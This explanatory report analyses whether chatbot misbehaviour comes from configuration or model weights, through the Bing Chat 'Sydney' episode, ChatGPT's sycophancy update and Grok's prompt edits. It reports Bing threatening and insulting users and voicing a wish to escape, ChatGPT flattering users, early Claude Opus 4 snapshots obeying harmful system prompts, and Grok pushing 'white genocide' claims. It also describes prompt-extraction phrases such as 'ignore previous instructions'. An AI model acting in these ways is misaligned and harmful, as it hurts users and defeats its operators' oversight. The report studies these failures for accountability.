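# Tracing chatbot misbehavior to configuration or to model weights

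## Which parts of a chatbot can cause what it says?

When a public chatbot says something alarming, the source of the fault determines what the company must fix, which of its other products have the same problem and who takes the blame. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok is a service built around a language model. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training produces and which stay the same between conversations. Given some text, the weights determine how likely each possible continuation is. The company adds written instructions, a memory of the user, a search tool, filters and the software that runs the calculation. People outside the company see little more than the reply. They asked where the fault lay after Microsoft's Bing Chat turned hostile in February 2023, after ChatGPT began to flatter its users in April 2025, and after Grok, made by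 Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in July 2025. Nearly every published answer came from the company that ran the chatbot.

### One message, from keyboard to reply

Suppose a user types "I want to put my savings into my brother's restaurant. Good idea?" and the chatbot replies with an enthusiastic yes that doesn't mention risk. Several parts of the service could have caused this answer.

Before the model runs, software assembles its input. The input begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden subjects. The operator is usually the company behind the app, but it can be an outside developer who pays to use the model through a programming interface (API). Editing the prompt requires no training and can take effect the same day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the flattery episode,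 describes how the company sent out new prompt text late on the same Sunday it concluded that something was wrong. Users rarely see such edits. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that several parties can change a system prompt at any time, and reproduces changes that xAI made to Grok's prompt within one week of July 2025, including a line about dry humor. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a system prompt for its apps, but its *System prompts* explains that this version is for some chats with web search turned off and that the company does not publish the others.

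How strongly a system prompt affects a chatbot depends on the model's training. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to resolve conflicts between them. Developers and users cannot override a few rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rest are defaults that an instruction can change. A line like "be supportive of the user's plans" may therefore have almost no effect on one model and a large effect on another.

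After the system prompt, the software adds the earlier turns of the conversation and whatever the service has stored about the user, such as a remark last month that their brother is a gifted cook. The user supplies this material, but the company decides how much of it reaches the model and can change that with a software update. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that in July 2026 Claude's memory changed from a daily summary to separate entries that the system consults and revises during a chat. The conversation on the screen may also differ from what the software passes to the model. In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, discarded most of the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. Users noticed forgetfulness and repetition, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that finding and confirming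 the cause took over a week.

If the service searches the web, it adds retrieved content, such as pages, posts or profiles, to the same input. This is the only part that strangers can change, because whoever writes a page that the search tool fetches can edit it at any time. Operators can limit what is fetched. Since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, administrators of organizations on Anthropic's platform can switch off page fetching or restrict it to listed sites. Links in a reply sometimes reveal the source.

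The service's configuration then determines which model's weights produce the reply, and the model can vary. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that sends each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at more length. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Anthropic also switches models for safety. Its classifiers, small models that screen requests, send some prompts to a different Claude model, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users will see a notice and a label on the reply. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Code switched from Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log and left the answer text unmarked, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had measured.

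The model's weights turn the whole input into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training on a large amount of text teaches the model to use language, and post-training then shapes its manner and limits. At OpenAI, post-training starts with examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The result depends on which signals the company uses and how heavily it counts each one. If a signal based on thumbs-up clicks counts for too much, the model may learn to praise users' restaurant plans. OpenAI concedes that training can teach behavior it did not intend, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons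 and then behave badly in new situations.

Only the developer can change the weights of a closed model, and it does so slowly. GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had five major updates in its first year. Users may not be able to tell that the weights have changed, because the model's name in the menu can stay the same. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. Reverting is much faster than updating because the old weights still exist, and OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the previous version.

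Reasoning effort and sampling settings affect how the weights are used. Reasoning effort sets how much intermediate text the model produces before it answers. Anthropic lets users of its apps choose the level, but most people leave such menus alone and get the company's default. Sampling turns probabilities into words by drawing the next token at random, usually after discarding the least likely candidates. Developers have long been able to adjust this draw, though some newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, can reject requests that try. Because the draw is random, the restaurant question may get a warning nine times and an enthusiastic yes the tenth, so a single screenshot cannot show how often a fault occurs.

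Serving software runs the model across many chips, and engineers at the company, or at a cloud firm that hosts the model, can alter that software at any time. It can also go wrong without any change to the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several problems to such faults, including Thai characters in the middle of English replies. Changes to the serving setup are sometimes visible from outside. OpenAI's API returns a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server setup behind each reply, and *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) urges researchers to report it. The paper describes a test in which one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) of GPT-4o was given the same moral dilemma in identical wording on two dates. It answered "yes" 30.3% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14, and the rates held steady within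 each session. The results don't show what changed between the sessions, but they make it risky to treat a shift in behavior as proof of new weights.

The last part is the filters, which can block a request or a reply. They are often trained models, but an operator can add, tighten or remove one without changing the chatbot's weights. Blocks are easy to see on the API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a response that includes a refusal code and names the policy area. A filter seldom adds text to a reply, and when it fails, it lets through what the rest of the system produced.

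### Two kinds of cause

A company can remove a **configuration-level cause** by changing the configuration alone, but it can remove a **weight-level cause** only by changing or replacing the weights. Configuration means everything an operator can change without retraining, including prompts, retrieval, memory, session limits, reasoning effort, sampling, filters and serving software. Post-training counts as weight-level because it changes the weights.

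How far a fault can spread depends on whether it lies in the weights or the configuration. A fault in the weights can appear in every app, bot or API that uses them, while a bad prompt affects only the places that use that prompt. Anthropic's edits to its app prompt do not affect the API, and neither did the three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026.

An operator can often suppress a trained habit by adding an instruction against it, so a fix of this kind proves little about where the fault came from. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit suppressed flattery this way, but by the company's own account the flattery had arrived with new weights, which it withdrew the next day. A more useful test is to remove the suspected part and see whether the fault disappears.

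Replies alone cannot show whether a chatbot's behavior comes from its configuration or its model weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a preprint by a single author at a consultancy, gives a proof. Let P(w) be the probability that a model assigns to the next token w, and let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities that is zero wherever P(w) is zero. If serving software multiplies each P(w) by Q(w)/P(w), the resulting probabilities are exactly Q. Users could not distinguish this system from a different model that produces Q without adjustment. The proof is sound but concerns an extreme case, since a company would need to know Q for every possible input, which nearly amounts to owning the other model. Real configurations are cruder, and outsiders have some tests that can narrow down the cause.

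### The two-by-two comparison

The company has a better method, a factorial design, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines as varying several factors at once across all their combinations. Testers can then measure the effect of each factor and any interaction, which is the difference between the factors' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Two versions of the weights and two of the prompt give four combinations.

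Suppose the company released new weights and a new system prompt in the same week, and the chatbot began answering with a delighted yes. Testers send the restaurant question a thousand times to each combination of weights and prompt and count the replies that urge the user to invest without mentioning risk. The rates in the two tables below are invented.

| Only the prompt matters | Old weights | New weights |
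|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 1% | 1% |
| **New prompt** | 12% | 12% |

The new prompt adds 11 points with either set of weights, and the new weights add nothing. The company should therefore restore the old prompt, since restoring the old weights would not help. Something roughly similar happened with Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers ran an ablation, removing lines of the system prompt to see the effect of each, and traced a 3% drop on one evaluation to a line that capped the length of replies. The drop was the same on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic measured this itself, on one evaluation and two closely related models, but testing the same prompt change on different weights is the right kind of evidence.

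Configuration and model weights often both matter, and their effects add up. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, tested nine models under four system-prompt conditions. The prompt affected the scores, but the gap between the leading models and the rest remained.

The other invented table is the troublesome one.

| A permissive model meets a bad prompt | Old weights | New weights |
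|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 1% | 1% |
| **New prompt** | 1% | 30% |

Neither the new weights nor the new prompt raises the rate on its own. Adding their separate effects to the baseline gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1%, but the testers find 30%, so the interaction accounts for 29 points. (In the earlier table the sum is 1 + 0 + 11 = 12%, which matches what the testers found, so the interaction is zero.) Restoring either the old prompt or the old weights lowers the rate from 30% to 1%. An engineer who restores only the prompt can therefore correctly report that the prompt caused the misbehavior, while a colleague who restores only the weights can correctly report that the model allowed it.

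This fault is configuration-level by the definitions above, because changing the prompt removes it. But the weights may also contribute. If the company changes only the prompt, the permissive model stays in service, and people who write their own prompts on the API could get the same behavior from it.

Something very similar happened during the development of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that early snapshots would help with clearly harmful requests, but only with a custom system prompt. Given prompts for deceptive applications, such as a medical app that sold sham products, the early snapshots complied in almost every case. With the same sort of prompt, the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. Anthropic found that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, though it did not think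 this was the sole cause.

Epidemiologists have long had a vocabulary for causes that act only together. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) borrows the example of a lamp, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The light goes out if any one is removed, so each is 100% responsible for the light and the shares add up to 500%. In such cases, the question of what percentage of a chatbot's bad reply came from the prompt has no answer. The paper's other example is phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a particular amino acid. Every diet on Earth contains that amino acid, so genes account for all the difference in who gets the disease. On an imaginary planet where everyone has the mutation, diet would account for all of it.

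The same thing can mislead a chatbot company. If it edits prompts every week and retrains twice a year, most of its incidents will follow a prompt edit, and it may conclude that its weights are sound. *Educational note*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, draws a related distinction between a state, such as carrying a gene, and an event, such as eating a certain food. A permissive model is a state and a prompt edit is an event, so investigators who ask what changed on the day of an incident will find the edit and may miss the model's permissiveness.

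### Why choosing a checkpoint is a deployment decision

Training produces many checkpoints, and the company's staff choose which one to release. As with the wording of a prompt, they make this choice close to launch and can reverse it within about a day without training anything. But the choice changes only the weights the chatbot runs on, so a fault that only a rollback removes has a cause in the weights, even though staff released it through a decision made at launch.

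OpenAI reported that before its April 2025 update, some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The reward signals can fairly be blamed in part, but people also chose to replace the checkpoint already in service despite the testers' warning.

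By contrast, Anthropic did not release an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an outside firm hired to test the snapshot for deception and sabotage, advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to the same deference to harmful system prompts, changed its post-training and released a later version, without results from Apollo's tests on the final model. If Anthropic had released the early snapshot, a developer's harmful prompt would have triggered many of the resulting incidents, but the decision to release that snapshot would have been as much a cause of them as the prompt.

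## Why did Microsoft's Bing Chat turn hostile in February 2023?

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. Within ten days it had insulted users, threatened one of them and urged a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. The episode is one of the hardest in this report to explain. Microsoft blamed long conversations and capped their length. Outsiders suspected the chatbot's secret instructions, its access to news about itself, or a model that OpenAI had not finished training.

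### From a test in India to the front page

Microsoft had been testing the chat feature for years under the codename Sydney. A company spokesperson said the tests began in India in late 2020 with "earlier models" (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that the first version ran on a model called Turing-Megatron and the 2023 version on the best model OpenAI had produced, with gradual iterations in between.

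On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called "Sidney" that had turned abusive after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." In another reply, which Willison (2023) quotes, it called itself "perfect and superior".

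Mollman could not confirm that these replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. But Gupta posted more than two months before the public learned the codename, so a hoaxer would have had to know it already. The forum is now offline, though an archived copy survives.

The public preview started in February, and within days users had extracted the chatbot's system prompt, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt, with commands such as telling it to ignore previous instructions. The prompt named the chatbot Sydney and instructed it to keep that name secret. Microsoft confirmed to the Verge that the leaked rules and codename were real, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

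Hostile conversations were circulating by then. When one user asked for showtimes for *Avatar: The Way of Water*, the chatbot insisted that the film had not come out because the year was still 2022, and it called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing (Engadget, *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*). It told Marvin von Hagen, who had posted its rules on Twitter, that he was a potential threat and that its rules were more important than not harming him. On February 16, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose published an account of a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Roose had steered part of the conversation by asking about a hypothetical dark "shadow self".

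Microsoft had offered an explanation the day before in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the preview's first week. On February 17 the company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. On March 14, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of it all along.

### Did long conversations cause the hostility?

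In its first-week post, Microsoft said the problem arose in sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two reasons. Long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes reflects the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

Parakhin gave a more specific mechanism on Twitter. A chat model receives the conversation as one long text in which markers show who wrote each part. He said there was a tagging issue, and that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what. It then continued the existing pattern, and the most likely continuation of an argument is more argument. Users who wrote rude or strange messages for several turns could push it into predicting what they would say next. Parakhin's remarks fit either a software problem, in which the markers were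 wrong, or a weakness in the weights, in which the model failed to follow correct markers.

Several known cases fit Microsoft's account. Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, so the November thread is consistent with a model that mirrors its user's tone.

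Microsoft's testing method may also explain why its staff did not see more of this behavior. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) describes a pipeline in which a conversational agent played the user and GPT-4 labeled the resulting chats for harmful content. Parakhin conceded that this simulated user was "very nice by default" and no replacement for real people. A polite tester would rarely start the arguments that made the chatbot hostile.

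Still, an association between long sessions and hostile replies is weak evidence that length was the cause. If every reply had a 0.5% chance of turning hostile, wherever it fell in the conversation, the chance of at least one hostile reply in a session of *n* turns would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 2.5% for five turns, 7% for fifteen and 22% for fifty. Long sessions would then produce far more than their share of complaints even though length had no effect on the model. The causation can also run the other way, because a user who gets a bizarre reply is likely to keep going to see what comes next. To establish that length matters, Microsoft would have to show that the rate of hostility *per reply* rises as a conversation goes on, and neither of its February posts gives such a rate.

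The success of the turn limit doesn't settle the question either. In the post that announced it, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft justified the cap by saying that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures show that the cap would inconvenience few people, but they don't compare the model's behavior at turn three with its behavior at turn thirty. Parakhin was right to call the limit the fastest fix rather than the best one, because it kept users out of the situation in which the chatbot had misbehaved without changing how the model responded to it.

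After Microsoft capped the length of conversations, Mollman found that Bing declined to continue when asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft had evidently added an instruction, a filter or some training in addition to the cap. The company says it was changing the product daily.

Microsoft then raised the limit to six turns per session, and by March 4 to eight (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*). Even if the chatbot had stayed civil in these longer sessions, that would not have shown that length was harmless, because the model was changing too. In the same weeks Microsoft introduced a setting for "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies, which Parakhin said selected between differently fine-tuned models as well as different prompts. Roach, in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, likewise describes the company lifting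 the restriction slowly while it refined the model. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell which change was responsible for any improvement.

The comparison with ChatGPT is informal but more informative. ChatGPT had no five-turn cap in those months, and its users had long and provocative conversations with it. In a February 2023 forum post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples of Bing's hostility and judged many of them new or worse than anything from ChatGPT. The two services differed in their models, prompts and use of search, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. It does suggest that long sessions alone were not enough to cause the hostility.

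### The secret name and the news about Bing

The leaked prompt explains some of what alarmed people, including the name Sydney. It may also explain the chatbot's hostility to people who had published its rules, since one of those rules forbade it to disclose the name. TechRadar suggested that the threat to von Hagen arose from this kind of clash. When a model has been instructed to keep a secret and a user boasts of having revealed it, a hostile reply is an obvious way to continue the story.

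But the rules that TechRadar quotes concern search results, copyright and confidentiality. None is an instruction to insult anyone, and none relates to a dispute over whether the year is 2022. The prompt could still have made a model already prone to hostility more hostile, as in the earlier restaurant example, where a new prompt and new weights caused harm only in combination.

Outsiders could not be sure that they had the whole prompt. Microsoft confirmed the rules and the codename to the Verge, but Parakhin implied that the real prompt also contained sample exchanges, which the leaked versions mostly lacked. This gap matters because sample exchanges can set a chatbot's tone more firmly than rules do.

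Search results are a better explanation of whom the chatbot attacked. Microsoft confirmed in April that the top results went into the model's input, so Bing could retrieve articles about its own bad behavior within days of their publication. It had already retrieved von Hagen's tweet when it threatened him. When a Tom's Hardware reporter asked about its bad press, it named two people who had "harmed" it and said it would like to sue several publications, including the New York Times. *AI #1*, a collection of transcripts and commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a case in which Bing called an article about itself misleading and a hoax.

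Forum commenters at the time worried about a loop in which each published transcript became material for the next one. This is plausible because a model that continues text could adopt an unstable and vengeful character if its input included several articles describing it that way. The effect would also grow with press coverage, which fits the order of events in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024). The leak of the prompt made the news on February 10, and by February 14 there was a report of the chatbot reacting badly to an article about the leak.

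However, retrieval cannot have started the trouble. Gupta's chatbot was already claiming to be beyond criticism in November 2022, when there were no articles about Sydney to retrieve. The *Avatar* quarrel was not about Bing's reputation either. News articles probably explain whom the chatbot saw as enemies, but not why it was so ready to quarrel.

### Was it an unfinished GPT-4?

Many technically minded observers suspected that the cause was in the model's weights. Hubinger offered what he called a scary hypothesis: such failures might be harder to train out of larger models, and Microsoft had said its model was more powerful than ChatGPT's. Commenters on the same forum proposed a simpler explanation, that Microsoft had used an early GPT-4 checkpoint with only part of the usual post-training.

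They argued that Bing's training lacked reinforcement learning. A model trained only on sample dialogues learns what a polite conversation looks like, but it is never penalized for what it does once a conversation goes wrong. One odd reply then puts it in a situation unlike its examples, which makes the next reply odder, and the errors accumulate. This would explain why Bing repeated itself and got worse as sessions went on, and why ChatGPT, which had been through reinforcement learning, seldom did the same. It would also trace the long-session problem Microsoft described to the model's weights.

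The March announcement confirmed part of this. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote in a blog post that users of the preview had already experienced "an early version" of GPT-4. GeekWire and Fortune (2023) both quote that post, so Microsoft is the only source for the claim, though it had little reason to invent it. Mehdi did not say what post-training the early version had received, but some commenters took his statement as proof of their whole theory.

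OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and says it spent about six months making the model safer before releasing it in March 2023. Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in late summer 2022, at first without safeguards. Given these dates, the model Microsoft put into Bing in February 2023 could have had most of OpenAI's later training or almost none.

In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes the report, and Roach adds that the warning mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. If they were right, OpenAI expected this sort of fault before the launch and thought that training would reduce it, which makes the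 report the strongest published evidence that the cause lay in the model's weights.

Some statements by Microsoft staff count against the most extreme version of the theory, that Bing was running a raw model. Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering, said in a launch presentation that Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behavior through fine-tuning. By the beginning of March, Parakhin was describing the models behind the new switch as "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed", meaning that at least some of them had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. But that training may have been part of the fix, so his description doesn't show how the February model was trained.

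Others suspected the text from which the model first learned language. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the examples suggested it had learned from dark corners of the internet, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*. He also noted that the training data was a black box. But ChatGPT learned from a lot of internet text too, so this cannot explain why Bing was worse.

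### The November complaint and the missing test

Gupta's complaint could support or weaken the checkpoint theory, depending on which model answered Gupta, which Microsoft has not disclosed. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* places the tests in India and Indonesia between November and January, but Microsoft's spokesperson said they began in late 2020, and her phrase "earlier models" covers the whole period.

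If the model in the earlier tests was an early GPT-4, the same weakness probably carried over into the launch, which would support the checkpoint theory. If it was an older model, two different sets of weights produced very similar abuse, and the cause is more likely to be something the two versions shared. Microsoft might have trained both on the same sample dialogues, given both much the same prompt, or let both run long sessions without a limit. Of these, only the sample dialogues would have acted through the weights.

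Under either reading, the complaint weakens the claim that the problem came to light only through public use. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Parakhin said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no negative feedback of this type. But a description of the problem had been on Microsoft's support forum since November. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the thread in February, said the company's representative there had no idea what was going on.

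The factorial comparison from the previous section would have separated most of these explanations. Microsoft could have run the February checkpoint and the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March through the same thirty-turn arguments, with and without the Sydney prompt, using a fixed set of search results. If only the February checkpoint gave hostile replies, the weights would be the main cause, and the turn limit would have hidden the problem without fixing it. If the released GPT-4 became just as abusive under the same prompt, there would be little reason to blame an unfinished model. Counting hostile replies by turn would also test the claim about long sessions, and replacing the articles about Bing with unrelated pages would measure the effect of the news.

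Outsiders could do only part of this. After March they could give the leaked prompt to the released GPT-4, but they did not have the February checkpoint, whose behavior was in dispute. They also lacked the complete prompt, the search results Bing had retrieved, and the number of turns in most of the conversations posted as screenshots. The 15-question threshold and the description of the model as an early GPT-4 therefore come only from Microsoft, and the account of OpenAI's warning comes from anonymous sources. The turn limit is compatible with nearly every explanation. On this evidence, the most likely one is that the model's post-training was immature and that long, hostile conversations led it to misbehave, with the prompt and the news supplying much of what it then talked about.

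## What did unauthorized edits to Grok's prompt do in February and May 2025?

Microsoft never released a test that could settle the Bing case. xAI was quicker to name a cause when Grok misbehaved in February and May 2025, blaming an edit to Grok's instructions within two days of each incident. People can use Grok in its own app or by tagging @grok in a post on X, the social network that xAI also owns. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of those public exchanges, dates the integration with X to March 7, 2025, between the two incidents.

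### The February line about Musk and Trump

xAI released its Grok 3 model in February 2025, and some of its answers were unflattering to its owner. When users asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Musk. It also put Donald Trump first when asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) describes xAI's quick fix for the second problem, a prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases. The team promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause.

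On the weekend of February 22, users noticed that Grok's answer about misinformation had changed too. They had turned on its "Think" setting, which displays the text the model writes before it answers. According to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025), this text referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Trump or Musk. TechCrunch reproduced the behavior once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again.

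Meanwhile, other users had extracted the instruction. eWeek reported that one asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when answering the question. Another, who posts as Wyatt Walls, published the screenshots described in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Both found a line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In Walls's post, which Latin Times (2025) reproduced, the line appears in the part of the prompt that handles search results. The edit was therefore an instruction to disregard some of the pages the search tool had fetched, not an instruction about what to think of Musk.

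Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the line on X that Sunday. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes his explanation that an employee had pushed the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." Babuschkin added that this person had come from OpenAI, that xAI had reverted the edit as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. He also presented the incident as a success for openness, since users could read the prompt. The Decoder objected that the prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin called that instruction a precaution against the text appearing in replies by accident.

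The evidence for xAI's explanation is unusually good. Users obtained the same prompt line in different ways, the company confirmed it, and the old answer returned after xAI removed the line. When Nolan asked Grok the question after the reversal, it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation." The edit had hidden an answer that the model would otherwise give.

By April 13 the answer had changed again. The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now called the question of who spreads the most misinformation inconclusive, even after rephrasing and follow-up questions. This time xAI said that the prompt had not changed. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder later suggested that xAI might have fine-tuned the model, which would change its weights, or adjusted its output probabilities, which would be a configuration change. Two models with different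 weights shifted in the same direction, which points toward something they shared, such as search results or a filter, though xAI could have retrained both. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

### The replies of May 14

On May 13, Musk shared a post claiming that each of the white crosses along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* reports that when users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race who had been killed. That week the Trump administration was resettling a group of white South Africans as refugees, citing claims of "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that courts and human rights groups have disputed.

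The next day, @grok began adding this subject to replies about other things. When a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a figure and then discussed attacks on white farmers and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reproduces the reply. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes similar passages in replies to questions about a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Grok also explained the subject to one user in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks. CNBC reporters got such replies from several X accounts, so not all the screenshots were forgeries.

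The replies stopped within hours. Someone then deleted many of them, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. On Thursday evening the company posted a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full. xAI said someone had changed the prompt of "the Grok response bot" on X without authorization at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy, and the person who made it had bypassed the review process for prompt changes, according to the statement.

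xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that its automated systems missed.

Publishing Grok's prompt on GitHub soon tested xAI's review process. GitHub lets outsiders propose edits, and one user proposed telling Grok always to treat claims of "white genocide" as true. An xAI engineer accepted the proposal. *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report reprinted by NZCity, says that xAI reverted the edit before it could take effect on X. The edit's author argued that if a stranger could get this far, an employee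 would have an even easier time. But the edit never reached users, so some later step worked, even if that step was only a colleague noticing in time.

### Why the prompt is the likeliest cause

The February and May edits are the clearest configuration-level cases in the public record, and the May symptoms were more distinctive. In May, Grok's odd replies began suddenly, returned to one theme whatever the question, came from one interface and soon ended. Each of these facts alone would be weak evidence of a configuration-level cause.

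A sudden start and a quick end also fit the release and rollback of a bad checkpoint, but xAI would first have had to train that checkpoint. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that changing a model's weights to promote a particular view takes much more time and skill than this change seemed to have involved. He also expected a change to the weights to affect only relevant questions. He thought the simplest way to make Grok answer a baseball question with a lecture on South Africa was to put text about South Africa in front of every question.

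Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but he described two other ways a model could become fixated. If xAI had fine-tuned Grok on a small set of new examples, the model could have learned the pattern too strongly and applied it everywhere. He expected such training to make the model worse in general, but in the Henderson reply Grok still addressed the question before changing the subject. The other possibility was amplifying the model's internal features, as Anthropic did in 2024 with the features that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting version of its chatbot, Golden Gate Claude, brought up the bridge in nearly every answer. An operator can do this without retraining, so it would also count as a configuration-level cause.

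Where the fault appeared is better evidence. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, traces the replies to the @grok account on X, and xAI also named that bot's prompt in its statement. If the fault had been in weights that the bot shared with the Grok app, it should also have appeared in the app. Someone could have checked this that day by sending the same baseball question to both, but the press reports concentrate on X.

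*Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, an article by computer scientists in The Conversation, reports that independent researchers got similar replies by placing an instruction about "white genocide" before users' questions. The article's example instruction is almost word for word the edit that the outsider proposed on GitHub. This shows that a short instruction is enough to produce the behavior, but not that xAI's prompt contained one like it.

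The prompt and the weights both contributed to the result, as in the earlier example of the lamp. Grok's replies brought up South Africa as instructed, but many then called the claims "debated" and noted that, according to official data, the farm murders were part of wider crime. The instruction apparently had more influence on the subject of the replies than on their conclusions. A model trained to follow its operator less readily might have left South Africa out of a baseball reply. xAI could still remove the fault by changing the prompt alone.

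### What xAI did not disclose

xAI did not name the author of the May edit. Gizmodo noted that the statement did not even say outright that an employee had made the change, and speculated that Musk had, while conceding that it had no proof. Someone at xAI who had seen Grok correct Musk the day before could equally have wanted to please him. The company also gave no account of what had happened to the person responsible, which bears on how far blaming a "rogue employee" excuses a company.

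The technical gaps matter more for tracing the cause. xAI didn't publish the text of the edit or say when it reversed it. It also didn't explain how the edit's author got past review or, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out, why nobody noticed at first. Outsiders can't reconstruct how often the fault occurred either. *Asking Grok* collected 169,137 pairs of user posts and Grok replies from March 7 to May 28, a period that includes May 14, but had to leave out pairs in which either post was no longer available. The deleted replies are therefore missing from the data that could have shown how many questions set off the lecture.

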